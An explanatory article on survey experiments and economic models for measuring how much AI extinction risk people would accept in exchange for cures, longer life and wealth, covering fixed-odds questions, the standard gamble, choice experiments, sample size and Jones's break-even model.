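# Survey Experiments on Trading AI Extinction Risk for Cures, Longer Life and Abundance

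## What it means to trade extinction risk for a benefit

In survey experiments on this trade, researchers ask people whether they would accept some chance that every human dies as a result of artificial intelligence (the extinction risk) in return for a large benefit, such as the end of disease, much longer lives or great wealth. Few researchers have asked the public about this trade directly. Surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) more often cover hopes and fears separately.

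Adam Kruger published a web page where visitors vote on a simple version of the bargain. In his scenario, experts are confident that they know how to build artificial superintelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. They are also confident that building it has a 90% chance of bringing utopia and a 10% chance of causing extinction, in which "every human being on Earth is killed". In the utopia, medicine cures all diseases, people live as long as they want, and "everyone has more wealth than the richest person alive today". The experts will build the system only if a majority approves it in a global vote.

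Kruger's survey question is a trade-off question, meaning that it states both a risk of catastrophe and a benefit offered in return. Any trade-off question has six parts, and an author can change each one independently.

| Part | Kruger's version | Other possible versions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% extinction, 90% utopia | 1%, or one in a million; a middling outcome as well |
| Catastrophe | Every human dies | Civilisation collapses; people survive but lose control |
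| Benefit | No disease, lives of any length, vast wealth | Only one of these; a cure for a single disease |
| Beneficiaries | Everyone | The respondent; rich countries; later generations |
| After a "no" | The experts do not build the system | They try again later; a rival builds it anyway |
| Who decides | A majority of the world's voters | The respondent alone; a government; a company |

Kruger's two probabilities add up to 100%, so they exclude a superintelligence that is merely useful, or one that does great harm but leaves most people alive. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 10% chance of killing them all comes to 800 million deaths in expectation (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The certain death of 800 million people would still differ from a 10% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

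The benefit bundles several promises, so a yes vote does not show which one persuaded the voter. Someone with a sick child, for example, may vote yes for the cures and not care about the money. The wealth is also hard to picture, because if everyone is richer than today's richest person, money can no longer buy some things that a billionaire can buy now, such as other people's labour or the best plot on the coast.

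In a global vote, one ballot among billions will almost never settle the outcome, so respondents may say yes more readily than they would if they alone had to press the button. A yes majority also imposes the gamble on everyone who voted no, and on infants, who presumably do not vote. Kruger tells voters only that nobody builds the system if no wins, and does not offer them the choice of waiting for better odds.

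Voters must also assume that the experts know the odds, though in reality nobody does. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that there is no scientific method for determining the chance that AI kills off humanity, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Stipulating the odds is still useful, because if everyone accepts the stated 10%, people who vote differently must differ in what they value, since they agree on the risk. The method fails to the extent that people ignore the stated figure. A voter who thinks the true risk is 50% may vote no for that reason and be counted as refusing a 10% risk.

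### Superintelligence, extinction and lesser catastrophes

In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. There is no settled test for whether a system qualifies, but the term usually means a still hypothetical AI with abilities well beyond those of humans.

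American respondents now also meet the word "superintelligence" in another sense. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the definition of AI in existing US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, and so would include a spam filter. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, so both terms are in official use. This affects Kruger's scenario less than it would most questions, because the scenario describes what the technology might do. But a pollster who simply asks Americans whether they favour superintelligence can no longer assume that they have a hypothetical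 machine in mind, and comparisons with answers from before the order are doubtful unless both questionnaires define the word.

"Extinction" has a clear meaning, but discussions of AI catastrophe often include other outcomes. People in the field often give their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about a list of expert estimates that runs from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Part of that spread may arise because the experts were estimating the probability of different outcomes.

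Formal surveys also group extinction with outcomes that people survive. In 2023 a survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority give very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another 2023 result, that 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Writers often shorten such figures to "the risk of extinction", but they are upper limits on the respondents' estimates for extinction alone.

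For someone weighing a trade, extinction is very different from disempowerment or collapse. Disempowered people go on living, possibly in comfort, and might enjoy the cures. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild. After extinction, nobody remains to receive any benefit, and no later generations are born. A person could consistently accept a 10% chance of humans losing control to machines and refuse a 10% chance of everyone dying, or do the reverse if they thought some forms of subjection were worse than death. Researchers cannot distinguish between these preferences if their survey asks only about "catastrophe".

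### Questions that resemble a trade-off

The 2023 question to AI researchers measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was, not whether they would accept that risk in exchange for a benefit. A respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may still want AI companies to continue because they expect great benefits if it is avoided, while a respondent who puts it at 1% may want them to stop. Likelihood estimates therefore cannot substitute for answers to a trade-off question, even when both contain the same percentage.

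Questions about worry and expected harm are even further from measuring a trade-off. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, and 51.7% said that it would have unintended valuable ones. If the same people rated both statements, at least 21% agreed with both, since the two shares add up to 121%, and they could do so without contradiction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, also found that many respondents report both positive and negative feelings about AI. These answers don't show which view would matter more to people if they had to choose, as they must in a trade-off question.

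Other survey questions are about what should happen. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans in its poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes 64% of adults as wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until its makers prove it safe, and reports that human extinction or enfeeblement ranked among respondents' top reasons for not developing it. These results are good evidence of caution, but the institute attaches no probability to the danger and no benefit to going ahead, and "safe" can mean anything from no risk to about the risk of flying. Someone who would take Kruger's bet at odds of one in a million could agree with every statement.

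A survey could ask "What chance of human extinction from AI would you tolerate?" without saying what benefit would come with the risk. If two respondents answer one in a million, one may be thinking of better chatbots and the other of an end to cancer, and the researcher cannot tell. The institute's *Superintelligence survey*, an open online questionnaire that accompanies a book by its president, Max Tegmark, leaves out the probability instead. Respondents read a short passage on what superintelligent AI might add to civilisation and the worry that it might end up controlling us, then answered, among other questions, whether they want it to exist. The institute published the answers of the first 14,866 people. They each had to guess the odds themselves, so a yes may come from someone who sees hardly any danger or from someone who sees plenty and accepts it.

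*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine the highest probability of doom that a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth from AI. The planner takes the place of a survey respondent, and the result depends on the values the economists give the planner. The model can therefore show what a set of values implies, but not whether anyone holds them.

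### What random assignment adds

Kruger's page offers every visitor the same trade, a 10% risk in exchange for utopia. The votes can show how many visitors accept it, but not whether the size of the risk affected their choice. Perhaps each visitor would have voted the same way at 1% or 30%.

To find out, a researcher would use random assignment, which means letting chance decide which version of a question each respondent sees, and which makes the survey an experiment rather than a poll. Suppose a computer randomly assigns each of 2,000 people, with equal odds, to read about either a 10% or a 1% chance of extinction, with every other word identical. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will contain roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, temperaments and opinions about technology. If clearly more people say yes in the 1% group, the lower risk is almost certainly the reason. The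 researcher could test other parts of the question the same way, by having half the respondents read about cures and half about wealth, or by having half vote with the world and half decide alone.

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell why two groups answer differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The paper gives several likely causes: the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, they were a different sort of people from AI researchers, they picked from ranges while the researchers typed in a number, their version of the question included an added remark about "unimpeded" development, and they answered more than two years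 later. Because these differences occurred together, nobody can say how much of the gap each one explains. If the organisers had added the remark for a random half of the audience, they could at least have measured its effect.

Random assignment does not control who takes part in an experiment. Visitors to a web page about superintelligence probably care about the subject more than most people do, and an experiment among them measures how the wording affects them. To make a claim about a whole country, a researcher also needs a sample that resembles the country. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and random assignment helps only with framing.

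### Why people ask

People who build AI have publicly described both the possible benefits and the risks in this trade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance". In the same essay, he called the risks serious, including the loss of control over AI systems, and argued that companies must slow down. He has also put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News.

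Kruger supports his scenario with estimates of this sort, quoting or citing Hinton, Amodei, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. The percentages match, but only Hinton's clearly refers to what happens in Kruger's scenario when the gamble fails. Hinton spoke of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", while Bengio and Amodei were talking about catastrophe and Musk about a chance that AI "goes bad".

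In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalled that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, or imagined building it as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. Kruger's voters are asked about just such a gamble, with the odds fixed. Amodei's objection is a good reason not to treat their votes as a verdict on AI policy, since a person who refuses a 10% risk may be glad to see superintelligence built at 0.1%, and Amodei argues that developers can lower the risk. It is a weaker reason not to ask the question, because Amodei accepts that the risk will never fall to precisely zero, so someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable for which benefits.

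## How a survey can find the risk a person would accept

A person's maximum acceptable risk is the highest risk they would accept for a given benefit. Researchers can ask people whether they would accept a stated risk, ask them to name their own limit, find the odds at which they consider a gamble and a sure outcome equally good, or infer the limit from a series of choices. Economists have mostly used these methods to study medical treatments and public spending, so the evidence on how well they work comes from those fields. Medical results cannot stand in for answers about extinction, because a patient who accepts a 10% risk of dying from a treatment accepts it only for themselves.

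### Fixed-odds and threshold questions

A fixed-odds question, such as Kruger's, states the probability and asks for a yes or no. It is easy to answer and resembles a referendum, but each answer reveals little about the highest risk the person would accept. Someone who accepts a 10% risk may go no higher than 11% or as high as 60%, and someone who refuses it may accept 9% or no risk at all.

Researchers learn more if they give different odds to different people. Suppose that 62% of one random group accept a 1% risk, 41% of a second group accept 5%, and 30% of a third accept 10% (invented numbers). If everyone who would accept a higher risk would also accept a lower one, about 21% of people have a limit between 1% and 5%. The median limit is also in that range, at roughly 3.3% if acceptance falls in a straight line between those two points. The researchers still don't know any one person's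 limit.

Economists use the same format to find out what people would pay for things that have no market price. In *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research*, Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016) asked 1,022 students in four European countries whether they would make a single payment of €30 toward the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Students could answer "do not know", so those who were unsure did not have to invent a preference. The researchers also asked for reasons, to set aside students who were rejecting the question itself.

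When someone says yes to a price, some researchers ask again with a higher one. This narrows down each person's limit, but Catalano and colleagues note that the average can then come out lower than the first answers implied, possibly because respondents take the new price as a hint about quality or think they are now valuing something else. Similarly, someone who is asked about a 10% extinction risk just after accepting 5% might wonder whether the experts have changed their minds.

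A threshold question asks people for the highest risk they would accept. In *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021) used one with German patients who had had a low-risk melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The patients read descriptions of two equally effective treatments. The first was a year of drug treatment with side effects. The second, option 2, had no side effects but could cause sudden, painless death. The patients then filled in the blank in "I would choose option 2 if up to ____% of patients" would die from it.

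The median patient accepted a 1% risk of death to avoid mild to moderate side effects, but the mean was 10% because a minority wrote down large numbers. The same could easily happen with extinction risk, so a mean reported alone would be close to useless. The researchers also excluded 17 of the 150 patients for inconsistent answers, such as accepting more risk to avoid blindness in one eye than in both. The form has another drawback for AI because it encourages people to answer in whole numbers out of 100. Someone whose limit for extinction is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and few people think in such figures, so "No more than 1 in ____" would suit them better.

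Researchers can also find the limit without asking for a number, by changing the risk until the respondent's choice changes. *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) reviewed 43 studies that used this approach. In one of them, Devereaux and colleagues told patients and physicians that someone with an irregular heartbeat who takes no blood thinner has a 12% chance of a stroke within two years and a 3% chance of severe bleeding. They said the drug warfarin would cut the stroke risk to 4%, and they initially set the chance of severe bleeding with the drug at 25%. They then varied the bleeding risk to find the most each person would accept. On average, patients accepted 17.4 additional percentage points of bleeding risk, and physicians accepted 10.3. This method usually gives a range, because a person who accepts 10% and refuses 15% could have a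 limit anywhere in between.

### The standard gamble

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how good or bad a state of health is. The respondent chooses between living in poor health for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health, with probability *p*, or kill them, with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer changes *p* until the respondent cannot choose between the two, which is the point of indifference.

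Blome and colleagues describe two ways to search for this point. The interviewer can start with a certain cure and make the gamble steadily worse, or can jump between high and low odds and close in from both sides, which researchers call the ping-pong method. With invented answers from a person in chronic pain, the ping-pong method might go like this:

| Chance of cure | Chance of death | The person chooses |
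|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | The treatment |
| 10% | 90% | To stay in pain |
| 90% | 10% | To stay in pain |
| 98% | 2% | The treatment |
| 92% | 8% | To stay in pain |
| 94% | 6% | Neither; both seem equally good |

At indifference, the value of the sure thing must equal the average value of the gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Economists call this value utility (*U*):

*U*(pain) = *p* × *U*(full health) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(death)

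By convention, full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so *U*(pain) = *p* = 0.94. The person's maximum acceptable risk of death for a cure is 1 − *p*, or 6%.

A researcher could use the same procedure for AI by offering a choice between keeping today's world for certain and taking a gamble between utopia and extinction. Someone who is indifferent at a 10% extinction risk rates today's world at 0.9, on a scale where extinction is 0 and utopia is 1. The method fails for someone who refuses the gamble at any odds. The equation then gives today's world a utility of 1, as if it were already as good as utopia, when the person may just be unwilling to trade.

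The answers also depend on how the researcher lays out the odds. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, surveyed 302 British adults online about seizures caused by brain tumours. Participants compared ten years with seizures against a gamble between ten years of perfect health and death, using a table that listed the chance of death from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. For a condition with one seizure a year, during which the patient stays aware, the mean utility was 0.504. That implies a mean acceptable risk of death of about 50%, which seems very high, even though the description also covered the wider effects on the patient's life. Robinson and colleagues warn that such a list may draw people toward the middle. In addition, 56% of participants found the task difficult or a little difficult.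 Steps of ten points would be far too coarse for extinction risk, because they group a person who would accept 9% with one who would accept one in a million.

Even a clear answer depends on more than how much a person wants the cure. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life for better health instead of risking death. The two methods gave different values for the same health states. The gap disappeared once the researchers corrected for loss aversion (minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain), for the tendency to react to probabilities out of proportion to their size, and for the fact that people don't value every extra year of life equally. A refusal to gamble on utopia could likewise come partly from a general dislike of gambles with a terrible downside and partly from contentment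 with the present.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, and nobody has to name a limit. One option might offer an end to all disease with a 3% extinction risk, and the other neither the cures nor the risk. After enough such choices, a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. A simple equation for the value (*V*) of an option is:

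*V* = *b* × *B* − *r* × *R*

Here *B* is 1 if the option ends disease and 0 if it does not, and *R* is the extinction risk in percentage points. The coefficient *b* measures how much the cures add to an option's appeal, and *r* how much each percentage point of risk takes away. An option with neither cures nor risk has a value of zero, so people are indifferent when *b* − *r* × *R* = 0. Solving for *R* gives:

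maximum acceptable risk = *b* / *r*

Suppose that *b* is 1.2 and *r* is 0.3 (again invented numbers). The maximum acceptable risk is then 1.2 / 0.3, or 4%. In the usual statistical model, the share of people who choose the cures over an option with a value of zero is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*V*)). With these coefficients, 65% would choose them at a 2% risk, 50% at 4% and 23% at 8%. The researcher works backwards from the observed shares to the coefficients that fit them best.

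Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, derive the same ratio and state its assumptions. Each additional percentage point of risk must matter as much as the last, the safer option must carry none of the risk, and the two options must be otherwise equal. The last condition is easy to forget when there are several dangers. Someone who would accept at most a 4% extinction risk, or at most a 20% risk of mass unemployment, in return for the cures has not agreed to both together, because either one alone offsets the full benefit.

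An experiment on AI would also need a term for how much people like or dislike the technology itself, apart from its risks. If involving superintelligence lowered an option's value by 0.6, the acceptable risk in the example would fall to (1.2 − 0.6) / 0.3, or 2%. Without that term, the researcher would mistake some of this dislike for fear of extinction.

### A medical example

Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, used a choice experiment to measure the risk of death that patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would accept from treatment. They invited 1,139 people from a cancer registry in the eastern United States, and 176 completed the survey. Each patient imagined a newly diagnosed friend similar to themselves and made eight choices, each between two treatments for that friend. The treatments differed in the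 time before the cancer returned (3, 5 or 10 years), how far side effects limited daily life, the chance of a hospital stay for severe complications, and the chance that the treatment would kill the patient within three months (0%, 1%, 5% or 10%). The researchers set the higher death risks above those of any real early treatment to find the point at which people would stop accepting them.

About 65% of the sample weighed benefits against risks. This group would accept a risk of death of up to 8% (95% confidence interval 6.1% to 9.9%) for two more years without a relapse, with minor limits on daily life. They would accept 5% if the limits were moderate.

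The published coefficients roughly reproduce these figures. With minor limits, going from three to five years without a relapse raised a treatment's value by 1.856. Raising the risk of death from 0% to 10% lowered it by 2.326, or about 0.233 per percentage point. Dividing 1.856 by 0.233 gives an acceptable risk of 8.0%. For moderate limits, the same calculation gives 4.5%, slightly below the published 5%, because the value did not fall at a constant rate as the risk rose.

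Another 28% of the sample based their choices only on the risk of death and would not accept any increase for the benefits on offer. The remaining 7% answered more or less at random. The 8% figure for acceptable risk of death therefore leaves out the most cautious patients and does not describe the whole sample. The size of the cautious group depended on the statistical model, and a simpler model with two groups put 53% of the sample in the group that responded only to the risk of death. Sutphin and colleagues add that some of these patients may have focused on that risk to avoid the effort of comparing everything else.

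Another medical experiment shows how far off the straight-line formula can be. Juan Marcos Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 174 adults with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder, and 109 parents of children with it, about gene therapies that might cure it or kill the patient. According to the American Society of Hematology's *Individuals with Severe Sickle Cell Disease Express High Risk Tolerance* (2023), adults with moderate symptoms wanted at least a 34% chance of losing all their symptoms before they would accept a 10% risk of death. For a 30% risk of death, they wanted at least 37%. If only cure and death had mattered, and each percentage point had counted equally, tripling the risk should have tripled the chance of a cure they required.

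Two methods can also produce similar averages but different results for the same person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, had 249 people complete both a choice experiment and a step-by-step threshold exercise about devices for blocked leg arteries. The mean acceptable increase in five-year mortality was 13.0% by the first method and 13.8% by the second, but for 48.2% of participants the two results differed by more than two percentage points. A two-point gap is small when the average is 13%, but for extinction risk it could be the difference between accepting 0.1% and accepting 2.1%. A single exercise of this kind would be a poor basis for classifying individual respondents as cautious or reckless.

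### An experiment on extinction risk from AI

Researchers have already used choice experiments to study AI policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared two proposals for regulation whose features varied at random, including whether the purpose was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Those options carried no stated risk of extinction. To measure a trade, a simple design would give each respondent one fixed-odds question, with three details chosen at random:

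> Suppose experts agree that a new AI system has a [1% / 10%] chance of killing every human being. If that does not happen, it will provide a cure for [Alzheimer's disease / every disease] to [everyone in the world / people in rich countries only]. If nobody builds it, life will go on as it does now. Should it be built?

Three details with two possibilities each make eight versions. The computer picks each detail independently, so the researcher can compare everyone who read "1%" with everyone who read "10%". The other details will appear about equally often in both groups.

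| Detail that varies | If acceptance differs | If acceptance hardly differs |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | The stated odds affect people's answers | People ignore the number, or have limits below 1% or above 10% |
| Size of the benefit | Curing more diseases persuades more people | One cure is already enough, no cure is enough, or people pay little attention to scale |
| Beneficiary | People care who receives the cures | They would support or oppose the system whoever benefits, or they missed the detail |

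The researcher could also test whether the effect of a benefit depends on the level of risk. If curing every disease raised acceptance a great deal at a 1% risk but not at all at 10%, that would suggest that many people weigh benefits only when the danger is below some level.

Two more groups of respondents would make a weak result easier to interpret. One would read that the extinction risk is zero, so anyone who says no must have another reason, such as distrust of AI companies or disbelief in the stated odds. The other would read about the risk but no cures, so a yes would suggest careless reading or a wish for AI for its own sake. After the main question, the survey should ask respondents what they think the true risk would be, to identify those who did not believe the stated odds.

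The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the difference that the researcher hopes to detect. Suppose that 30% of people would accept the 10% risk and 35% would accept the 1% risk. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that does not exist (the 5% level). Under the standard formula, each group needs:

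*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference. Because the difference is squared, smaller differences take many more people to detect. Detecting a gap between 30% and 40% takes only about 350 people per group.

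Two groups of 1,370, or 2,740 people in total, would be enough to test all three details, because each detail splits the same sample in half. About 340 people would answer each of the eight versions. Testing combinations of details takes far more people. The researcher would need about 11,000, four times as many, to find out whether the effect of a bigger benefit differs by five percentage points between the two risk levels. A survey of 1,000 people could easily miss all of these effects, so a non-significant result would not show that people don't care about the size of the risk.

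Two risk levels can show whether the odds matter, but they give only a crude estimate of the maximum acceptable risk. A more precise estimate would need more levels, perhaps from one in a million up to 20%. Researchers should also keep their conclusions within the range that respondents saw. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies that extending patients' preferences beyond the levels in a study is generally not valid, according to *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* (2026) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The myeloma study went beyond its levels when it gave 30% as the highest acceptable risk of a hospital stay, although no patient saw a risk above 20%.

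### When one person answers every version

Showing all eight versions to every respondent would save money, because a few hundred people would supply thousands of answers. The researcher could also compare each person's answers across versions, which removes much of the noise caused by differences between people.

When a survey asks the same person about several levels of risk, only the first answer is unaffected by the other questions. Someone who reads about a 1% risk and then a 10% risk can see what the researcher is varying, and may refuse the second just because it is worse than the first. The same person might have accepted 10% if they had seen nothing else. The result would show that people can tell a large risk from a small one when they see both, but not that the number affects someone who considers a single proposal, as a voter in a referendum would.

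Earlier questions can also pull later answers toward them, an effect known as anchoring. *Influenced from the start* reports that changing the starting point of the search in time trade-off exercises moved the mean value of a health state by 0.19, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. If answers to a standard gamble on AI shifted by that much, the highest risk someone appears to accept could go from 5% to 24%. The evidence from step-by-step threshold exercises is less worrying, since four of the five studies in Hauber and Coulter's review that tested for starting-point effects found no statistically significant difference. In the fifth, about resuscitation with a risk of brain death, people's limits depended on whether the odds started out good and got worse or started out terrible and improved. That scenario is probably the closest of the five to a question about extinction,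 because it was hypothetical and its worst outcome was catastrophic.

A sensible compromise is to randomise the order, analyse everyone's first answer separately, and use the later answers to study how individuals trade one thing against another. The analysis must also treat each person's answers as related. Eight answers from each of 500 people give less information than one answer from each of 4,000, because someone who refuses one version is likely to refuse the rest.

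### What hypothetical answers can show

All these methods measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose in an imagined situation. A 2025 draft guideline for drug companies, FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, contrasts them with revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they would choose in reality.

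In medicine, researchers can check survey answers against real choices by following patients to see which treatment they take, although Hauber and Coulter still listed this as work to be done. No such check exists for extinction risk, because nobody has ever had to make a binding decision to accept or refuse a stated chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for all disease. So nobody knows how far the answers are off, or in which direction. Some respondents may say yes because no one will die as a result, while others may say no because they lose nothing by refusing an imaginary cure. Those who refuse might feel differently if their child were dying and the offer were real.

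Some evidence suggests that the circumstances people imagine greatly affect the risk they would accept. In *Preferences for potential benefits and risks for gene therapy*, Gonzalez's team asked people with milder sickle cell disease, and parents of children with milder disease, to imagine a future with worse symptoms. The chance of a cure that they required from a potentially fatal therapy then fell by more than half. Those respondents knew the disease well, but people have no comparable experience of utopia or extinction, and many may be forming an opinion for the first time as they read the question. Even among Blome and colleagues' melanoma patients, only 67.7% agreed that their answers reflected well how they felt about different states of health.

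The wording of the question can also affect how much risk people accept. Blome and colleagues asked patients for the highest risk of death they would accept, and suspect that patients would have accepted riskier treatment if asked for the lowest acceptable chance of survival. More people may therefore accept a "90% chance that humanity survives" than a "10% chance of extinction".

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the level of acceptance in any one group. If hypothetical bias raises acceptance by about ten percentage points in every group, the difference between the 1% and 10% risk groups stays the same, although the bias could also be larger when the promised benefit is more fantastic. If 35% accepted the 1% risk and 30% accepted the 10% risk, that would be decent evidence that the stated odds affect survey answers, but poor evidence that 30% of the public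 would vote for a real 10% chance of extinction.

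## How much risk the promised benefits could justify in theory

A respondent who would accept at most a 5% risk of extinction in return for superintelligence may be cautious or reckless, depending on how much the benefits would improve on life today. Economists have used formal models to estimate the break-even risk, at which taking the gamble and refusing it are equally good.

### Jones's model

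Later work builds on a model by Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagined an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year it runs. A social planner decides how many years to run it, after which consumption stays constant. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the planner is choosing the size of a single gamble. The published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

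If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *T* the number of years, then:

consumption = today's consumption × *e*^(*gT*)

chance of survival = *e*^(−*δT*)

To compare the two, the planner needs a value for a year of life. Jones starts with the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. This figure means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a danger that would probably kill one of them. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 for each of those years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of average consumption.

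Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% (*g*) but carries a 1% chance (*δ*) of losing everything. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that chance is as bad as a 6% cut in consumption, so the extra year is worth the risk at first. As people grow richer, however, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The planner stops running the AI when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ*, or ten, times a year's consumption.

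How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic or log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. With a curvature of 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3 an eighth. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% differ enormously:

| Curvature | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
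|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a more than 50-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports this as the risk that "people with log preferences" would take. Those people are hypothetical, and Jones did not survey anyone.

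If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature, because the ratio *g*/*δ* is only 5, while a year of life is already worth six years of consumption. The planner uses the AI only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%.

The one-in-three figure is the total risk at the best stopping point, and the break-even risk is higher. If the planner had to choose between no AI and a single gamble on a 55-fold rise, they would accept any risk up to 40%.

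### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a one-time gamble like Kruger's. As an illustration, suppose extinction has a value of 0 and present life a value of 6, in units where a 1% rise in consumption at today's living standards adds about 0.01. A 1% risk of extinction then lowers expected value by 0.06, so a lasting rise in consumption of about 6% would make up for it.

If success is worth *S*, a gamble with an extinction risk of *p* is worth (1 − *p*) × *S*. Setting this equal to 6 gives:

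break-even risk = (*S* − 6) / *S*

The top of the fraction is what people gain if the gamble succeeds. The bottom is that gain plus the 6 they lose if it fails. For a 50-fold rise in consumption:

- With log utility, *S* = 6 + ln(50) = 9.91, and the break-even risk is 39%.
- With a curvature of 2, *S* = 7 − 1/50 = 6.98, and the break-even risk is 14%.
- With a curvature of 3, *S* = 6.5 − 1/(2 × 50²) = 6.4998, and the break-even risk is 8%.

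If the AI instead doubles everyone's remaining life, and each year is as good as a year today, *S* is 12. The break-even risk is then 50% whatever the curvature, because consumption has not changed. The same method gives break-even risks for other prizes:

| Benefit | Log utility | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
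| Consumption rises 50-fold | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited consumption | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |
| Remaining life doubles | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50-fold rise and doubled life | 70% | 57% | 54% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, increasing the promised rise in wealth from tenfold to 50-fold hardly changes how much risk it could justify. Survey respondents could therefore respond little to the amount of wealth even if they read every number and weighed it carefully.

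### Why wealth runs into a ceiling

When curvature is above 1, the value of extra consumption falls so quickly that total utility never passes a fixed limit. In the worked example, the limit is 7 with a curvature of 2 and 6.5 with a curvature of 3. Present life already has a utility of 6, so even infinite wealth can add only 1 or 0.5, respectively. Log utility has no limit, but consumption must grow about 2.7-fold for each additional point.

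Someone who can already afford good food, a warm house and three televisions gets little from a fourth television. They have limited time to enjoy what they buy, so past some point they would gain more from extra time than from extra goods.

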